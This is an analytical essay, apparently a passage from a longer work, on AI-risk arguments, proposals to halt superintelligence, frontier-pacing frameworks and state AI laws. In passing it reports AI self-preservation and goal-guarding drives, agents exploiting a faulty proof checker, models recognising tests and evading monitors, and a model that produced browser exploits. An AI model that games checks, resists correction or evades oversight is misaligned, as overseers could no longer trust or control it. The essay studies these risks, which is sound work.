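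Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could have a goal as stupid as turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel suspected it couldn't. Working everything out from explicit goals takes a lot of computing, so he thought other processes would partly drive any real mind, and that such a mind would drift away from a goal so "out of sync with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser answered that the goal is stupid only by human standards, and that a system with that goal would have no reason to change it, because doing so would lead to fewer images of Mickey Mouse.

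Muehlhauser is right if the system is organised around a fixed goal. If it isn't, its goals may well drift, but not necessarily towards anything that includes people. In his 2015 review, Goertzel tended to agree that a human-level AGI with friendly goals would probably come to pursue different ones if it were free to modify itself. This weakens his answer to Salamon, since a good upbringing matters less if its effects are likely to wear off.

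Muehlhauser relied on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives an advanced AI reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged. For example, a system whose goal is to prove theorems can't prove them once it is switched off. Goertzel thought this applied only if separate AIs were competing for resources, as animals do. Muehlhauser disagreed, because any system that makes plans can work out what it needs to carry them out.

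Goertzel's more durable objection was that these arguments show what is possible, whereas the Scary Idea is about what is probable. He pointed out that, according to thermodynamics, your head could in principle reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken. His point about "in principle" is fair, but the comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because several companies are training AI systems to pursue goals through long and difficult tasks, and no company is working toward the outcome in his example.

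### Whether human values are fragile

The third premise is that leaving out a small part of what people value could spoil the whole result. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that is given the goal of making people smile and paralyses their faces into permanent smiles. Each correction rules out only one bad method, so if the developers forbid the AI to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

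Goertzel doubted that human values were particularly fragile, because they have changed over the centuries and already take many forms. But this evidence comes from people passing values to other people, whose similar bodies, childhoods and instincts fill in whatever the teacher leaves out. It is weak evidence of how well the same values would survive being passed to a machine.

He gave a better answer in 2015, arguing that the smile example is a problem for systems that maximise an explicit reward, and that an AGI of another kind might absorb complex values by living among people. Language models partly support him, since they understand that someone who wants to smile doesn't want to be paralysed. But understanding a wish doesn't guarantee acting on it. The agents that exploited a faulty proof checker in the simulated mathematics conference presumably knew what a proof was. Developers are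 also using more reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get a high score, so Bostrom's example has become more relevant again.

### From proof to a 10 percent risk

Goertzel agreed that human values are complex, which was one reason he doubted that anybody could prove an AGI safe. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources must be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals while it rewrote itself, but it needed far too much computing to be practical. If he was right, a rule against building AGI before someone had proved it safe would be a permanent ban.

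Goertzel wanted the institute to publicly repudiate the Scary Idea, give a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition without such an argument. Muehlhauser conceded that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to work through the arguments and write them up for whatever he still believed. Goertzel said he would stop his own work if somebody gave him a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

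Bostrom's 2014 book made the case much more carefully, but it didn't persuade Goertzel. He thought Bostrom had shown that disaster was possible and then hinted that it was likely. For example, Bostrom called a chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" but didn't write one asking whether the default was utopia.

Not every argument for a halt depends on disaster being likely, though. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Goertzel had complained, with some justice, about people who said "almost sure" and retreated to "better safe than sorry" when he challenged them. But the weaker claim may be enough to justify a halt, because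 someone who thought Goertzel was 90 percent likely to be right could still find the remaining risk too high.

The weaker claim depends more on other premises. If AGI were almost certain to kill everyone, its benefits would hardly matter. If the chance were 10 percent, a halt would be justified only if it lowered the risk enough to outweigh both the benefits people give up by waiting and the dangers of the halt itself.

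### Advancing safety before capability

A person can accept much of this argument without supporting a ban. Muehlhauser and Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means prioritizing work that reduces risk over work that increases it. They reasoned that a safe AGI requires both the ability to build AGI and a theory of how to make it safe, while a dangerous one requires only the ability to build it. Work on capability alone therefore brings dangerous AGI closer.

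Suppose that people will know how to build AGI in 10 years and how to make it safe in 25. Any AGI built in the 15 years between will be dangerous. A breakthrough that brings AGI forward by five years without advancing safety lengthens that period to 20 years. Learning how to make AGI safe five years sooner, or delaying AGI by five years, shortens it to 10.

One of Goertzel and Pitt's nine ways of improving the odds was to advance AGI and its ethics together, because they didn't expect theory to get far without systems to study. This argument was strong in 2012, when the available systems were so limited, but it is weaker now that researchers have very capable models that nobody fully understands. They could study those models for years before running out of useful experiments. However, some problems might appear only in more capable systems, and studying present models would not settle those.

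Deciding which work to favour is also harder than the principle suggests. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better product, and the extra revenue can pay for a larger model. Funders would have to judge how each project is likely to affect both when AGI can be built and when it can be made safe. People who disagree about how AGI will arrive will often disagree about those effects.

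### What the current proposals would prohibit

The campaign for a halt became much more prominent in 2025. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which makes a stronger claim than the 10 percent argument. They expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if it is built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. They would make it illegal to keep more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, or to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI methods. They give no end date for the ban, but their argument would support it until techniques and understanding had changed a great deal.

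The Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement, reproduced in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

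If "superintelligence" has its usual meaning, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also gives, the Statement would let companies build human-level AGI, provided they stopped there. It doesn't say how anyone would recognise the stopping point or who would enforce it. These omissions probably made it easier for such different people to sign.

MIRI's draft agreement, published the following month, is far more specific. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped the development of general AI well before superintelligence, and before AGI that could automate AI research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out the main limits, measured by the number of arithmetic operations in training:

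| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping more computing power together than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide | Only in a monitored facility |

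These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, over ten times the most the agreement would allow. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they couldn't train new ones at anything near the present scale. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they think guessing too high would be much worse than guessing too low.

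The agreement would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train, including research into better AI chips and training spread across many locations. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow uses could continue. A technical body would update the limits. The coalition's governing council, initially just the United States and China, would decide unanimously.

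The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues do not settle the exact conditions for lifting it, but suggest that alignment research should first have succeeded for years and that experts should agree its methods will work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to continue development cautiously. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

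This standard is easier to meet than the proof Goertzel objected to in 2010, because experts can agree on a method without a mathematical guarantee. It is also less definite. Experts might agree too soon, under pressure from people who want the benefits, or some might refuse to agree however good the evidence became. The proposals would be easier to judge if they specified which experimental results would support lifting the halt.

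### Whether a halt could hold

Goertzel and Pitt thought governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They also thought a ban would fail, whether it came before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes it obvious to the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI could arrive fairly soon.

Before that moment, they argued, governments wouldn't know what to ban. Ordinary AI already ran search engines, trading systems and military planning, and no clear test distinguished it from early work on AGI. The 2009 roadmap workshop had failed to settle on one. Even if a government banned AI in trading, a programmer at a hedge fund could quietly replace the approved method with better learning code. Other countries would also see a rival's ban as a chance to get ahead.

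After the Sputnik moment, AGI would look too valuable to give up. Some countries would keep developing it while others negotiated, and the technology would advance faster than the talks. Cheating would be hard to detect, because AI research has no equivalent of the blast from a nuclear test. A widely broken ban could be worse than none, since it would move the work from cooperative countries to rogue ones. Goertzel and Pitt allowed for one exception, which was that a stall in progress after the Sputnik moment might give governments time to agree on a treaty.

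OpenAI's president says he thinks AGI is here, so that moment has probably passed, and progress hasn't stalled. The political part of their prediction has held up so far. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

Their technical argument has held up less well. They were developing OpenCog, which didn't need a huge data centre. Today's leading models need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only supplier of TSMC's most advanced machines. Governments can therefore count chips and operations without first agreeing on what AGI is. This rebuts much of the case against an early ban, although a ban based on these counts would also cover some large but harmless models.

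To enforce the limits, the coalition would have to find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and the countries' own intelligence services. New chips will soon outnumber old ones, but the old ones will still matter if there are enough unmonitored chips to train something dangerous. Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.

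Banned research is harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also compare permitted training runs with a list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures could help an oppressive government monitor its scientists, but they argue that without a halt, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would be a much greater danger to freedom.

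It is also easier to find a chip than to find out what it is being used for. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that it is hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. For example, reinforcement learning involves running a model on many practice tasks, which can look a lot like running it for customers. Inspectors might need to see the code and data, which companies and governments want to keep secret.

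### Efficiency gains and new methods

Better algorithms would steadily weaken any fixed limit on compute. Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, few enough to need no approval. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate of a factor of 6 each year, the same drop would take about two and a half years.

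The limit on chips would weaken in the same way. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in 18 days. To keep up, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually people's home computers.

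The agreement restricts research for this reason. If the restriction worked perfectly, efficiency would stop improving and the limits would hold. But progress can come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

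They worry even more about methods outside the present paradigm, because these would probably need far less compute. Sutton and Javed hope to build an agent that runs on 20 watts. If Sutton and Javed are right that AGI depends on new ideas, a small group might find one using equipment that inspectors would not notice. A halt would therefore be harder to enforce if Sutton is right about how to reach AGI than if the scaling companies are.

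### Copying and open-weight models

Anyone enforcing a halt would also have to deal with models that developers had already released. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it, and its developer can't recall the copies. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

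Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026, and in October it estimated six to seven months for cybersecurity. Public tests might also make open models look better than they are, because developers can practise on the questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public test data, but eight to ten months on private data. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the gap in general ability.

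Even by the longer estimates, a single company or country can't gain much time by stopping at the frontier. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expected the next closest country to catch up within a couple of years. Followers might not keep advancing at the same speed, though, without leaders to learn from.

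A worldwide halt would stop the followers as well, so the lag would matter less than which models people had already released when the halt began. People could keep running those models on small groups of chips, and could improve them a little. Sixteen H100s could do almost 10²² operations of further training in two weeks, without anyone's approval. Models that trail the frontier can still be dangerous in some ways. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

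For this reason, Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before anyone trains a truly dangerous model. After that, inspectors would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would be much more intrusive. They count AI that can substantially automate AI development as dangerous. OpenAI's automated research interns still failed at more than half of their longer tasks in late 2026, so such AI may not exist yet. But a treaty signed in the next few years might need rules on running models that the 2025 draft doesn't contain.

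### Leaving or breaking the agreement

A government could also break the agreement openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in use, a country that seized its monitored data centres could begin a large training run quickly. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories instead, rebuilding them might take a decade or more, giving other countries far longer to respond. Scher and colleagues preferred to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

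Countries would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and cooperate during that time while the others made sure they couldn't go on to build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to build it seems unlikely to cooperate, so the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. These threats might deter a small country, but they are much less believable against the United States or China, because striking either could start a nuclear war.

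Both governments would need to be very worried before they accepted such terms. Goertzel observed that in a democratic society a rough intuition is enough to start a project, but stopping somebody else's takes an extremely strong argument or a lot of hysteria. MIRI thinks a crisis, a near miss or growing public concern could suddenly change governments' minds. In the meantime, it suggests that the United States and China first track their own chips, then tell each other about large training runs and test inspection methods together. These steps wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI, but they would address part of Goertzel and Pitt's worry about slow diplomacy. If the two governments later decided to stop, they would have much less to negotiate because they would already know where their chips were and have tried out the inspections.

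## The view that safety evidence should set the pace

Some people want companies to keep building more capable AI, but only as fast as the evidence shows they can do so safely. The best-known supporter of this approach is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He calls it pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wanted capabilities to grow slowly enough for work on the risks to keep up.

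Letting safety tests set the pace is attractive because people can accept the rule without first agreeing about the danger, provided they trust the tests. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away should expect the tests to keep finding nothing, so a promise to slow down if they find something should hardly constrain them, while someone who thinks it is close should expect the promise to take effect soon.

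### How a conditional commitment works

Several AI companies have made commitments of this kind in published safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to name in advance the capabilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards.

Suppose a company worries that its model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. To measure this, it asks 100 novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, half of them with the model's help. Before it sees the results, it decides what would count as dangerous (say, a doubling of the success rate) and which safeguards it would then require, such as filters that block such requests and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If 10 of the 50 novices succeed without the model and 24 of the 50 succeed with it, the success rate has more than doubled.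 The company then holds the model back until the safeguards work, which it checks by having people try to get round them.

The company should decide what to hold back based on the risk. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but the company's staff and agents can still use the model to build its successor. If the worry is that people will lose control of AI research, the company has to restrict internal use or delay training.

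In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with stricter protections. The commitment changed what Anthropic did, but this was an easy case because the protections were ready and the release did not have to wait for them.

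This view is harder to apply when the evidence is unclear. Testers who find a dangerous ability know it exists, but they can miss one if they don't try hard enough or if the model recognises the test. When testers find nothing, two companies that both call their policies "evidence-based" could therefore respond in opposite ways. A company that slows down only when it finds danger would carry on, while one that continues only when it has shown safety would stop.

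### Choosing what to measure

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a single number that every company could track. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, also called the pretraining loss. For each piece of text, or token, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate

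loss = −log(probability).

They then average the results. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50 percent chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 10 percent chance adds 2.30. A lower loss therefore means better predictions.

Pachocki expected further transformative abilities when OpenAI's models reached a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as developing a successor to the current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hoped the field would agree to such limits and called the article the company's most important publication in a while, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

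There may not be long to agree on one. OpenAI's best unreleased model in November had a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, about seven times as fast as before. At that rate, OpenAI would reach Pachocki's range in two and a half to four months, in February or March 2027. At the old rate, it would have taken about a year and a half to reach the top of the range. This estimate is rough because it applies a trend from a few released models to an unreleased one.

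Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the article, gives the figures behind these drawbacks.

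His first objection is that the loss misses everything a model learns in the later stage of training, reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
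| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, though Pachocki had acknowledged the problem and suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a company could change how it finishes pre-training, end up with a higher loss, and still sell an equally good product after reinforcement learning. Making a model look worse on a broad set of tests would be harder, because the company would have to make the product worse or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives an extreme example. A very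 capable model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some text that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

Even honestly reported figures are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, and one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, although they predict the passage equally well. A shared set of texts, with the loss averaged over characters instead of tokens, would remove most of this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together such a set fairly easily.

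Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four recent Claude models, the larger ones behaved better, with the misalignment score falling from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But four models is a small sample, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising when it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitors to improve as well.

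He would keep loss as an early warning and add other measurements. Companies would measure the finished model's capabilities, test whether it can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up their research and how much people remain involved. This covers more of the danger than loss alone, but it also gives companies more to argue about when the measurements disagree, so they would need to decide beforehand which result would make them stop.

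### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Governments have usually relied on a simpler measure, the number of operations used in training. California and New York both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, wrote on X that outsiders often guess too high.

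Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability, and that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. A rule that applies only above that number could then miss some of the world's most capable models.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵ operations. That would help only for a while. If training efficiency keeps improving by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about 15 to 25 months.

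A commenter under backslashN's Shortform (2026), on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic's claim covers only "most" of its models, so the largest may well have used more. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and for making training data. A government could therefore learn more from a company's total compute, and how the company divides it up, than from its largest training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests publishing three figures, which are how a company divides its compute, the share of AI research done by AI, and how well people oversee the company's agents.

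A company can also estimate compute before training starts, while loss and test results come only once a model at least partly exists. It therefore makes sense to use a low compute threshold to decide which developers have to run the tests, and to use the tests to decide who has to slow down.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Pacing presupposes that companies will keep building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. Yoshua Bengio thinks people could get many of the benefits without agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a February 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without having goals of its own.

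Their design has two parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data, with a probability for each. An inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories instead of trusting the most likely one. The system would treat what people write as evidence to explain, taking into account that they can be mistaken or lying. An ordinary language model learns to continue the text, so it can pick up the writer's aims along with the facts.

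Such a system could help scientists find explanations and choose experiments. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent wants to delete a file. One theory, with a probability of 90 percent, is that the file is a spare copy, and then the chance of serious harm is 1 percent. The other theory is that it's the only copy, and then the chance is 80 percent. The overall chance of harm is

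0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.089,

or about 9 percent. If the limit were 2 percent, the guardrail would block the deletion. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would have allowed it.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build the system. It launched in June 2025 with about $30 million, a thousandth of what Nvidia invested in OpenAI the following February. In January 2026 he told Fortune that LawZero's work had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. His optimism is some evidence, since he had been among the most worried of the senior researchers, but he is judging his own project. A better test would be whether the method can predict as well as a leading language model of similar cost, and whether its probabilities of harm are accurate in new situations.

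The main objection is that people would turn the predictor into an agent. Anyone with access could ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. A few lines of software could run that loop, and the whole system would pursue the goal even though the predictor had no goals of its own. Companies would have a strong reason to build such systems, because customers pay for finished work. Bengio and his colleagues recognised this danger and did not think a technical design could remove it without rules about how people use the system.

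The idea still has some use despite this objection. An agent built this way would at least contain an honest predictor, which could also estimate how likely each plan was to cause harm. But someone has to want those estimates and accept them when they're inconvenient. The proposal therefore still depends, as pacing does, on companies being willing to hold back.

### The promise that Anthropic dropped

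In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

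Anthropic had several reasons. Its tests often gave ambiguous results, so it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had shown little interest in making other companies follow similar rules. A single company probably could not achieve some of the safeguards it would need for the most capable models. Kaplan told Time magazine that it made little sense to bind the company alone while its competitors raced ahead.

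The companies' usual argument against pausing alone is that it lets a less careful developer take the lead. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as arguing that a slowdown would probably be good if everyone took part, but "could leave everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the leading American companies are usually a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. These gaps are small enough that if Anthropic had stopped for a year, it would probably have lost its lead and some of its influence over the other companies.

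However, nearly every company can make the same argument, because nearly all of them think some rival is more reckless. If they all act on it, none of them will slow down. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have stopped when its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, inadequate safeguards alone are not enough, because the decision also depends on where its competitors are, so competition affects the pace at least as much as the safety evidence does.

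On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers share the complaint that Anthropic says one thing and does another, but they can't all want it to do the same thing next, because some are safety researchers and some want AI to develop faster.

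Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, had made a more specific version of this complaint in June, which Willison (2026) reproduced. He suggested that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The frontier would then stop advancing, and the leader would gain no extra power. Howard was pointing out that Anthropic says it wants to slow AI down but had kept its best model for this kind of research. He doesn't want a slowdown himself. His plan would work only while the others stayed behind, since the first to overtake the leader would have to make the same promise.

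### What the companies have done since

Anthropic's public position moved back towards restraint during 2026. According to Scientific American, the company said on 4 June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Amodei's September essay went further, saying that companies must slow down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial races are dangerous, but he pointed out that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he didn't think the industry should regulate itself.

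At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Audits can help enforce a limit only after somebody has set one.

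The clearest example of pacing so far came in November, when Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, because it had decided that those models needed better alignment and security than the company then had. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This is a real sacrifice for a company whose rivals are a few months away, and it's some evidence against the view that no company will ever slow down alone.

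The delay was also limited. It lasted six weeks, which is short when Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, according to an independent analysis reported by AP (2026). The delay also didn't stop the company from using the models it already had. By November, these included an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on Kaplan's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best public model. Amodei has suggested partly addressing this by waiting some days after training a new internal model before using it for capabilities research, so that people have time to test it.

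Delays of this kind can also lead to a sudden jump in progress when the limit ends, because the company can then use all the better algorithms researchers found in the meantime in a large training run. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and want to limit algorithmic research as well. They still think an imperfect limit would be better than none, because the extra time helps unless the later jump does more harm than the delay did good. They also noted that Pachocki hadn't said who would judge whether a company had reached a limit.

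### Letting outsiders in

Outside evaluators could be those judges. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Kaplan wants such evaluators to test unreleased models because those are most likely to speed up research.

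Giving evaluators access to a company's models, data and internal messages is a big improvement on relying on the company's description of itself. The evaluators can see material the company would never publish, and can say publicly if its claims are false. But unlike bank examiners, they aren't backed by a regulator that can order changes. They can only report, and the company can remove parts of what they write.

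In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers go faster. That is a sensible reason, and publishing the details could even have made the race worse. But the removal means that readers have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it. METR was allowed to say what kinds of evidence were missing, so readers can at least tell where the gaps are.

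### What the state laws require

American states have made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish a framework, but have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in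 2028.

These laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own promises. California can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its published framework. But the company writes that framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with its reasons. Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pause commitment under the law just as it did in February. None of the three laws sets a capability level at which a company must stop training, or requires government approval before a company builds a more capable model.

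Kaplan's disclosure reveals another gap in SB 53. A developer that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a framework, even if its other models are smaller. But it must publish a report with a new model only if that model is also above the threshold. A company could therefore release a smaller model that outperformed its large one without having to publish a report.

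*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the five principles for legislation that Amodei proposes in his November essay: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and pacing the frontier itself. The state laws cover much of the risk assessment and, once the Illinois audits begin, will cover part of the testing and auditing. The other three still depend on what the companies choose to do.

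## Whether money can buy time

If a lack of effort is the main thing delaying AGI, as Goertzel argues, then money should bring it closer. He put this to other AGI researchers in March 2009, when he, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general intelligence in Washington. Most doubted that money would bring AGI closer. The three published the highlights in a magazine as *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) and the full results in a journal as *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011).

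### What 21 AGI researchers expected

Eleven respondents were academics, including six PhD students. Most of the others led research at independent AI organisations or worked for technology companies, and all but four were doing AI research at the time.

They estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a person, solving problems as well as a third grader (aged about eight), doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human intelligence. For each milestone they gave a best guess and the dates by which they would be 10, 25, 75 and 90 percent confident. They also said how their dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year.

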